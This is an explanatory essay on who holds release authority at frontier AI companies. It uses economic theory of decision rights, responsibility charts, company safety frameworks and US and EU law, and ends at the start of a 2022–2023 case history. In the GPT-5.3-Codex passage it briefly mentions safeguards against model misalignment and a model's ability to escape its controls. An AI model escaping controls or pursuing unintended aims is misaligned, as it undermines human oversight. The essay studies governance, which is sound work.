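# Who can bind the chief executive? Decision rights and safety sign-off inside frontier AI companies

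## Decision rights, sign-off and the power to overrule

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Many also name a committee or officer who must sign off on a model, meaning record their approval, before its release. The companies wrote most of these rules themselves, and some of the senior leaders the rules apply to can also rewrite them.

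Whether such a procedure can hold back a chief executive who wants to go ahead is one case of an older question in economics about decision rights. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision, such as releasing a model. Economic research on the subject helps explain why a rule that looks firm on paper can depend on the goodwill of the person it constrains, though it does not settle what happens at any given AI company.

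### Four steps in a release

A hypothetical company has just finished training a model. The product lead writes a proposal to start selling it on the first of next month. A review committee reads the safety test results and either approves the launch or holds it. Engineers then release the model to customers, and over the following weeks a monitoring team looks for misuse and reports on how the decision turned out.

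Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split decisions in organisations into the same four steps: initiation (someone makes a proposal), ratification (someone chooses which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They group initiation and implementation as decision management, because the same people typically do both, and call ratification and monitoring decision control. In the invented company, the product lead and the engineers manage the release, while the committee and the monitoring team control it. Ratification here means approval by someone other than the proposer, so a chief executive who approves their own proposal to launch has not ratified it.

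The split exists because managers of a large company spend other people's money. Shareholders get what is left after the firm has paid everyone else, so they bear most of the gain or loss from a manager's choices, and an unchecked manager will sometimes put their own interests first. Fama and Jensen argue that large corporations, big partnerships, financial mutuals and non-profits all arrived at the same remedy of giving no individual exclusive rights both to manage and to control the same decision. Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments. In small firms where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen think it efficient to let them both propose and approve decisions, so long as they also own most of the firm and bear the losses from their own mistakes.

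The arrangement gets harder at the top of a large company, where the chief executive's proposals need a ratifier who does not work for the chief executive, namely the board. Fama and Jensen write that a board is not an effective control "unless it limits the decision discretion of individual top managers". To do so, it needs information that the chief executive has not filtered. Fama and Jensen therefore expect boards to ask lower-level managers about the top ones, and they expect senior managers, especially those on the board, to be safe from dismissal unless the board consents. By the same reasoning, the invented company's head of safety testing is a poor source for the board about the chief executive's launches if the chief executive can fire them without the board's consent.

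Fama and Jensen think that chief executives more often look dominant because they are good at working with the controls around them than because those controls have failed. Where control has failed, they predict that the firm will suffer against its competitors. An outsider will struggle to tell the two situations apart until a board or committee says no to the chief executive.

But the theory is about shareholders' money, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who hold no shares. Fama and Jensen count the stock market and the threat of takeover among the outside checks on managers of listed companies. Neither check does much for safety unless the harm leads to lawsuits, lost customers or regulation for the company.

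### Where the knowledge sits

Separating the roles leaves open who should have the right to approve. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) distinguish general knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, which is easy to pass on, from specific knowledge, which is hard to pass on. For example, a tester who has spent three weeks trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack has a sense of how close it came that a line in a summary table will not convey. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so sending the chief executive a long report is not enough.

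An organisation can move the knowledge to the person with the decision right, or move the right to the person with the knowledge. Jensen and Meckling draw the trade-off as two curves, plotted against distance from the chief executive's office. As the right moves down the hierarchy, the cost of poor information falls, because people nearer the work know more. The cost of inconsistent objectives rises, because those people want things that the chief executive does not. The best place for the right is where the two costs add up to the least. Even there, poor information and inconsistent objectives will still lead to some bad decisions.

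With a model release, the testers have specific knowledge of what the model can do. The chief executive, as Jensen and Meckling say of chief executives generally, may well have the best knowledge of the strategic challenges facing the firm, including how a month's delay would hurt it. A review committee is one way to bring both kinds of knowledge together, but it will not catch everything. Jensen and Meckling point out that after a bad decision it often looks obvious that some critical fact would have been easy to pass on, even though nobody knew in advance which of a great many facts would turn out to be critical. The same hindsight can distort a post-mortem on a launch.

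At the left-hand end of Jensen and Meckling's diagram, the chief executive's office holds every decision right, and the cost of inconsistent objectives is zero because it is measured against the chief executive's own objectives. They concede in a footnote that this assumes chief executives have no agency problem with themselves. For a safety hold, that is the assumption in doubt. Jensen and Meckling also leave enforcement to the chief executive's office, which rewards those who follow the rules and punishes those who break them, but nobody in the diagram does the same to the chief executive.

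### Formal and real authority

A board or committee can have the right to reject a proposal and still have little influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows little about the alternatives will usually approve it for fear of picking something worse.

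In their model a principal (a board, say) and an agent (its management) each try to learn what the possible projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability E and management with probability e, and for both of them trying harder costs more. If the board learns the facts, it picks its own favourite project, worth B. If only management learns them, management's favourite goes through, and on average that is worth a fraction α of B to the board. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. The board's expected payoff is then

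E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the board's own effort.

The middle term covers the case where the board rubber-stamps management's choice. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. Management's favourite project then goes through 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and the board picks for itself 20% of the time, even though the board has all the formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority shifts towards the subordinate when the superior has too many matters to look into each one, or when a decision is urgent. They remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to accept the annual report as it stands. A safety committee that receives test results the evening before a launch is in much the same position. Dividing authority among several superiors has less predictable effects. It can make a veto more likely, or it can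 let the subordinate play one superior off against another.

In their model, management also has a reason to keep quiet. When a subordinate and a superior want sufficiently different things, the subordinate does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate, because a well-informed superior will overrule. The safety committee most likely to say no may therefore get the least candid briefing. This seems a good argument for giving reviewers their own access to the AI model and their own testers.

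The timing of a review also affects which objections can stop a release. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later, at a cost. The principal then steps in only when the expected loss exceeds that cost. A company that releases first and reviews afterwards has adopted this arrangement, perhaps without meaning to. Moderate objections that would have delayed the launch are no longer serious enough to reverse it.

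The safety team can also hold real authority. If the chief executive has the formal right to decide but no time to study the tests, the safety team's recommendation will usually become the decision. To an outsider, a long run of accepted recommendations looks the same as binding sign-off, meaning sign-off that a senior leader cannot skip or reverse without facing consequences or getting another body's consent. To tell the two apart, the outsider would have to see a case in which a well-informed chief executive wanted to launch and was refused.

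### Authority on loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assert in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that nobody can write an enforceable contract over decision rights inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays at the top. The boss can still delegate informally, by letting a subordinate decide and promising not to take the authority back. No outsider can enforce that promise, so it lasts only as long as keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it.

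A small calculation shows what that condition involves. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers do not come from any company. Suppose that a safety committee has put a hold on a release. Overriding the hold gains the chief executive 10 now, in some common unit that covers revenue, publicity and a lead over rivals. Keeping the rule is worth 2 in each later quarter, because staff go on reporting problems and customers go on trusting the tests. One override destroys the rule for good. The chief executive counts next quarter's benefits at d times their face value, the quarter after that at d², and so on, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The later benefits add up to 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, which equals 2d/(1 − d). So the rule survives if

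10 ≤ 2d/(1 − d).

The rule holds at d = 0.9, where the right-hand side is 18, but breaks at d = 0.8, where it falls to 8. The threshold is d = 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the chief executive's horizon differs between the two cases; the committee, the wording of the rule and the danger from the model are the same.

A race between companies can lower d, the discount factor, which reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that there will be a later quarter worth caring about. Say that ordinary impatience accounts for a factor of 0.95, and that the chief executive sees a 5% chance each quarter that a rival wins the market and the company's reputation stops mattering. Then d is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the rule holds. If the 5% rises to 15%, d falls to about 0.81 and the right-hand side to about 8.4, which is less than the 10 gained by overriding, so the rule fails. It can fail simply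 because the chief executive believes the race will be over soon. A race probably also raises the immediate gain from overriding, and if that gain is 20 instead of 10, the rule fails even at d = 0.9.

By the same arithmetic, a penalty of 2 that falls on the chief executive at the moment of the override is just enough to preserve the rule at d = 0.8. That penalty might be an uncomfortable board vote or a duty to explain the override in public. Making overrides visible would also help. If staff and customers find out about them only half the time, the expected loss at d = 0.9 falls from 18 to 9, and the chief executive gains by overriding.

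This model is crude. Real rules tend to weaken gradually over several breaches, and some executives keep to a rule because they believe in it. The model also assumes, as Baker and colleagues do, that the top can always take authority back. Aghion and Tirole do not share this assumption. They allow that a contract, a corporate charter or the law may give somebody the right to make a specific decision that a superior cannot undo. The disagreement matters a good deal for AI companies because a chief executive who sets up a committee by memo can also withdraw its authority. Committee powers set out in the charter or a statute are more secure, although somebody must still be willing to enforce them.

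### What a responsibility chart can do

Companies usually set out decision rights in a chart, most commonly a RACI chart, which marks who is Responsible (does the work), Accountable (answers for it), Consulted and Informed for each task. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from a university project office, requires every task to have someone Responsible and says the Accountable person has final responsibility. TechTarget's *RACI matrix for project management success, with example* says only one person should be Accountable. The method is already used in AI work. *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* describes a chart of 22 fairness tasks in a health project, each with exactly one Accountable role. The instructions sensibly told contributors to record any disagreement in a notes column instead of forcing an assignment.

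RAPID, a rival scheme from the consultancy Bain & Company, stands for Recommend, Agree, Perform, Input and Decide (Rogers and Blenko, 2006, *Who Has the D?*). The recommender makes a proposal and may reject the facts and advice that people with input provide. People who must agree can veto the proposal. One person has "the D" and commits the organisation to a decision, which others then carry out.

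Filled in for the invented company, with RACI for two tasks and RAPID for the second of them, the chart might look like this.

| Role | Run the safety tests (RACI) | Approve or hold the release (RACI) | Approve or hold the release (RAPID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead | Consulted | Responsible | Recommend |
| Safety testers | Responsible | Consulted | Input |
| Head of safety testing | Accountable | Consulted | Input |
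| Review committee | Informed | Consulted | Agree |
| Chief executive | Informed | Accountable | Decide |
| Engineers | Consulted | Informed | Perform |

Drawing even a toy chart forces a choice that a vaguer policy can avoid. RACI has no letter for a veto, so once the chief executive is Accountable for the release, the review committee can only be Consulted. RAPID has only a weak veto. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* explains that a person who vetoes a proposal must offer an alternative or escalate the issue to the person with the D. In the invented company that person is the chief executive, so the committee can only slow a launch and force a conversation about it. To get binding sign-off, the company would have to give the D to the committee or the board.

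The charts help most when decision rights are fragmented, meaning that several people each believe they may decide the same matter, or nobody clearly may. Rogers and Blenko say the first situation leads to a tug-of-war and the second to a lack of accountability for crucial decisions. They also note that companies outgrow their habits. At a large British retailer, the founder had made every critical decision. The successor sought consensus, but the senior team no longer knew its role, and many decisions stalled. Such gaps tend to favour whoever is most senior. *Collaborative leadership in team science* observes that when nobody is accountable for an objective, research teams fall back on the hierarchy and look to senior scientists for solutions. In a company, the same habit would send an unassigned decision up to the chief executive.

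Neither scheme covers what happens if the accountable person ignores the chart, who would find out, or who could stop them. A chart also doesn't specify how long reviewers get with the evidence, whether a limited trial counts as a release, or who may redraw the chart. If the chief executive may redraw it, the chart is a useful record of how they currently prefer to decide things, but it does not constrain them.

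Evidence that the charts change anything is thin. Rogers and Blenko rely on Bain's own survey and on client stories. In their article, 15% of executives at 350 global companies said that their organisation helped the business outperform competitors. Bain's shorter version says that about 15% of companies practise effective decision making, which is a different claim. Rogers and Blenko also report that British American Tobacco grew faster than its rivals for nearly ten years after it reassigned decision roles, but we can't tell from one company, with no comparison group, whether the reassignment was the cause.

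The closest to a direct test is an experiment in the business service division of a large university. Schaubroeck, Ganster and colleagues (1993), in *A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification*, randomly assigned workers to a thorough discussion of their role with their supervisor or to a waiting list. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) cites the study as an example of responsibility charting. The discussions appeared to reduce role ambiguity and dissatisfaction with supervisors, but had no effect on other kinds of strain, physical symptoms or time lost to illness. Role conflict fell in both groups.

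There is much more research on role clarity in general. HCAMag's *Workload isn't the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* reports on a meta-analysis of 515 studies, which found unclear expectations more damaging than conflicting demands or overload, the other two main stressors studied. This is a reason to make roles clear, but it doesn't show that a chart does so. The ILO Encyclopaedia also warns that most studies of role ambiguity and overload measure them only once and rely on workers' self-reports. The benefit may also shrink with seniority. *Role Clarity and Organizational Level* (1978) studied 490 underwriting staff in 20 insurance offices and found that clearer roles went with higher perceived effectiveness overall, but the link was not significant at the higher levels. None of these studies measured whether a chart restrains the person at the top. Research on risk officers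 in banks comes closer to that question.

### Freelancing and overriding

Executive freelancing is when a senior leader commits the company, changes a product or launches something without the agreement of those who hold or share the decision right. The term is descriptive and is not established in research. An override is when someone with the authority to go against a reviewer's advice does so on the record.

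Suppose that the invented company's committee wants a hold. The chief executive, who has the D, reads the committee's reasons, writes down why the launch should go ahead anyway, and gives the order. That is an override, even if the launch turns out badly. Now suppose instead that the chief executive announces the launch date at a conference two days before the committee meets. This is not an override, because the committee has not decided anything yet. But the committee now has to decide whether to embarrass the company in public, when its job was to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. If the procedure required the committee's agreement before any commitment, the chief executive has broken it, even if the model is harmless.

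The label depends on who had the right to decide, and is weak evidence of who judged well. Some cases will be hard to classify. Where decision rights are fragmented, an executive may sincerely believe the decision was theirs to make, and then much of the blame belongs to whoever left the matter vague. A chief executive who can rewrite the procedure may do so the day before a launch without breaching it on paper. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive then both manages and controls the decision, and the sign-off no longer constrains it.

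### The case for executive discretion

There is a serious argument for giving chief executives a fairly free hand, and part of it is speed. Rogers and Blenko describe how Wyeth, a drug company, had a short window in which to build a plant for a promising arthritis drug, while information reached its senior executives slowly through overlapping committees. They say that speed, quality and execution distinguish decision making at the best-performing companies, and they think few people should have a veto. A chief executive also sees things that a safety committee does not, such as the company's finances or a rival's likely timetable. And a single decider is easier to hold responsible. Rogers and Blenko warn that consensus can produce lowest-common-denominator compromises. Aghion and Tirole add that groups of overseers may monitor poorly, because when several principals share the benefit of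 monitoring, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In their model, close supervision also discourages initiative, because people put less effort into proposals they expect a superior to overrule.

Much of this is right, but it supports less than it may seem to. Wyeth's remedy was to move many decisions down to the head of its biotech division, so its example supports having one clear decider, who need not be the chief executive. The arguments from information and responsibility support letting the chief executive override a hold, but not skipping the review, because the testers' specific knowledge mostly reaches the chief executive through the review, and it is hard to hold anybody responsible for a decision that left no record.

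Speed is the one consideration that favours acting without the committee, and how much it matters depends on whether the company can undo the act. The company should be able to withdraw a misbehaving model without waiting for a meeting, but a release can usually wait. If the company publishes the model's weights (the files that let anyone run it), it cannot take them back. In a close race a few days may still matter a good deal, so a company could set its reviewers a short deadline in advance. That seems better than letting the chief executive decide at each launch whether there is time for a review.

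In a dispute over a release, it makes sense to ask who held the decision right under the written rules and whether those rules were clear, then who actually acted and whether the review stopped the act, changed it or came too late. If someone ignored the review, the consequences they faced are the hardest thing to find out, but may also be the most informative. If they faced none, whether they respect the next hold will depend on how much they value the rule.

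## Who approves a release under company frameworks and the law

Published safety frameworks assign the same roles as the invented company's chart, but in prose and with more gaps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft.

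The chief executive can ignore a group that may only "recommend", but a launch without the consent of a group that must "approve" breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, make recommendations, which "OpenAI Leadership" can "approve or reject". OpenAI defines Leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Google DeepMind's framework (2025) requires approval. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level. General release follows only if the "appropriate corporate governance body", which Google chooses, approves the safety case.

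Companies revise these frameworks often. Five companies published new versions in 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) (version 3.4, July), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) (version 3.1, April), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April), the xAI (2026) framework (June) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) (February). The table gives the version each row describes. All rows follow the 2025 wording, and the 2026 texts may assign some roles differently.

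| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who may amend | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate ("all final decisions") | Board ("may reverse") | Chief executive or delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | Covers significant new agents used only inside the company, and Critical models during development |
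| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision first | Board, after consulting the Trust | Partly: security rules protect the model's weights before any release |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | Nobody named | Nobody named | Since version 3.0, covers large internal rollouts at certain capability levels |
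| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named | Nobody named | Partly: limits who inside Meta may use a high-risk model |
| xAI, 2025 versions | "Risk owners" for each area of risk | No approver clearly named | Nobody named | xAI, which "plans to continuously review and adjust" | Unclear, though the stated scope includes development |
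| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who write a recommendation to deploy | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named | Microsoft, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer | Partly: a pause in development if Microsoft cannot mitigate a risk |

"Nobody named" means only that the framework doesn't name anyone. A board can normally overrule its managers even if the safety policy doesn't mention this power. Writing it down still helps, because it gives directors a reason to ask for the test results and staff a reason to send them.

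In most rows, an executive with a stake in the launch makes the decision. Google's rule comes closest to requiring consent, though in early 2025 Google intended that consent to come from its own internal councils. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 of Google's framework extended the review of safety cases to large internal rollouts, which matters because a model can do harm inside the company that built it. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk found the section thin and concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

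xAI's row is the emptiest. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) includes the statement that it complies with California law, but under that law, as will become clear, a company need not name anybody who can stop a launch.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving a role to people outside management. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects part of the board. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Trust to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the Trust a better source of information but no veto over releases. Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023, including the conditions under which it would pause.

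### OpenAI's chain of review

A release at OpenAI starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. "High" means the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. "Critical" means it creates a new route. For a model at High, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.

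The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest other conditions. OpenAI says the group "will strive" to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. In each case, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

The chief executive or delegate may also decide without the group. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt", explaining that the group cannot "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. In RAPID terms, the group has input and writes the recommendation, but the decision does not require its agreement.

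OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. Staff may therefore learn of an override, but a decision made without the group would leave less of a record.

The group also depends on whoever runs the tests. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI assigned the tests to a Preparedness team, which was to report regularly to the group. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

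The chief executive answers to the board. OpenAI published the 2023 framework a month after its directors had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board to clear models before release. The framework left decisions with Leadership but gave OpenAI's board the right to reverse them. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a summary of press coverage at the time, the advisory group's recommendations were to go to Leadership and the board at the same time. The 2025 version is looser about reporting to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, but if it has to ask for a report, it may learn of a problem only after the launch.

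OpenAI created that committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that its first members included Altman, so the chief executive sat on a committee meant to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI reconstituted it without Altman, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases.

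Directors can delay a release more easily than they can reverse the chief executive's decision. If they are unsure, they can ask for another two weeks of testing without having to show that the chief executive was wrong. But they get their briefings from the company's leadership, which has the motive Aghion and Tirole describe for withholding information.

Until October 2025 the committee's powers rested on OpenAI's own decisions. That month OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. Before the restructuring could go ahead, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's issued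 a statement of no objection. Both documents set conditions.

Under those terms, the committee is part of the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board. On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

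Altman can no longer withdraw the committee's authority by memo, and OpenAI would have to answer to two state officials if it weakened the committee. The terms also let the committee act on dangers the framework does not cover.

But they do not require the committee's consent for every launch, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the committee acts. The two boards also overlap heavily. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business, and the terms gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. Directors may find it awkward to halt a launch after hearing the commercial case for it in another meeting.

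### Deciding whether a rule applies

Every framework covers only some models and some kinds of release, so somebody has to decide whether a particular release is covered. That person can avoid a review, without breaking any rule, by deciding that the framework doesn't require one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Its product head for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a report once the model became generally available. Google published a short report in mid-April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul promises were voluntary, so no regulator could rule on whether Google had broken them.

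Google's February 2025 framework tied approval of the safety case to "general availability deployment". By Google's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a capability level that required a safety case, so its launch did not skip any approval. But if Google labelled the release of a more dangerous model as something short of general availability, a very large number of people could use it before the governance body had approved anything.

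OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card, its usual safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. OpenAI later argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which it had already assessed, and introduced no new ways of interacting with users. It also published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page that May. The argument about o3 is reasonable, since a weaker model is unlikely to add much danger, but outsiders had to take the classification on trust at release, when they most needed the evidence.

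OpenAI published version 2 of the framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, as well as incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" capability gains. OpenAI also promises to publish findings for "major deployments". All of these phrases need interpreting. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination". This is one of the few matters on which the group decides rather than recommends, but Leadership can act without the group, so it is hard to know how final the determination is.

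The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was about which safeguards a covered model needed. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) that the framework required, and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these protections only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said that neither its tests nor experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

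The framework's text partly supports both readings. In its table of thresholds, the safeguards column for High cybersecurity calls for protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, includes the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A separate table lists a misalignment report as a potential response whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. The literal wording seems to favour The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading fits the reason for the rule, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to escape its controls.

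Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, it settled the ambiguity in its own favour at launch. It could have amended the sentence and published the change first. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public finding either way.

A harder test came later in 2026 with a model called Astra. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of one kind of training, was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and was rewriting the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as its first to reach the Critical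 level and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections. The halt rule had some force, since OpenAI stopped work it wanted to do, but OpenAI itself decided when its new safeguards were good enough to end the halt.

There are decent reasons to leave room for judgement. If every small update needed a full review, reviewers would have less time for dangerous models. Discretion can also favour caution. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It would help if companies published each classification before launch, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it. That would take little effort, and critics could object while the launch could still be stopped.

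### What the law adds

The company frameworks came before the laws, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators mostly accepted the companies' documents as they were and increased the consequences of ignoring them.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use and describe the governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading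 statements about whether it is following its framework.

SB 53 does not require a company to name an officer who approves releases. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The company pays it, and no executive is personally liable under these provisions. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest companies it is negligible. The embarrassment of a public case would probably worry a chief executive more than the fine.

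The law may do more for the flow of information. It protects employees who assess or manage safety risks from retaliation for reporting a serious danger and lets them sue if it happens. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors. Both measures help give boards the unfiltered information that Fama and Jensen thought boards needed.

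The law's weak point is that each company writes the rules it must obey. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. An executive could therefore loosen a rule and release a model before the company publishes the change or explains it.

OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, but its framework for the purposes of SB 53 is the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The newer document is broader in some respects. For example, it covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it is less detailed on decision rights. OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is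 acceptable, without saying by whom, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, its lawyers could argue that SB 53 does not apply to it.

Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers and executive leadership may propose amendments, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates are "presented to" the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not require its approval.

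New York's RAISE Act will add a second state enforcer when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, so the decision to release stays with the company. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Here too, the developer pays the penalties, and the law creates no personal liability for the executive who ordered the launch.

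The European Union goes into more detail on how a company divides responsibility. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk (large-scale harm from such models). A board committee or other independent body can oversee the risk. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, own it. Another executive supports and monitors their work, and an internal or external auditor gives assurance that the company's risk management is adequate.

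The Code suggests job titles for these roles but does not require the company to publish anyone's name. Under the Code, the monitoring executive should not also run research or product development. This rule is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of decision management from decision control, and neither American law has an equivalent. The Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto.

OpenAI's public account of how it meets these duties mostly identifies which company holds each one. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. An outsider can't tell from this what would happen if the Irish directors objected to a launch that Altman had approved in San Francisco.

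OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is enough for a board to ask questions before a launch. The provider pays the fine, and a chief executive who overrules the safety staff faces no personal penalty under the Act. British regulators, by contrast, can fine a senior banker for failures in the part of the bank they run.

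## GPT-4 in India and the disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo, 2022–2023

OpenAI had a procedure for clearing its models before release about two years before it published a safety framework. It shared the procedure with Microsoft, and three disputes about it in 2022 and 2023 damaged the directors' trust in Sam Altman. Most of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from press investigations and from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs its rival xAI. Both sources may be slanted against Altman, because the journalists relied partly on people who had fallen out with him and Musk's lawyers wanted to make him look dishonest.

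### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Bing search engine. Because a new model could reach the public through either company, the two set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review both companies' launches. Microsoft (2023), in a statement for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, dated the board's procedures to 2021, before any law required them.

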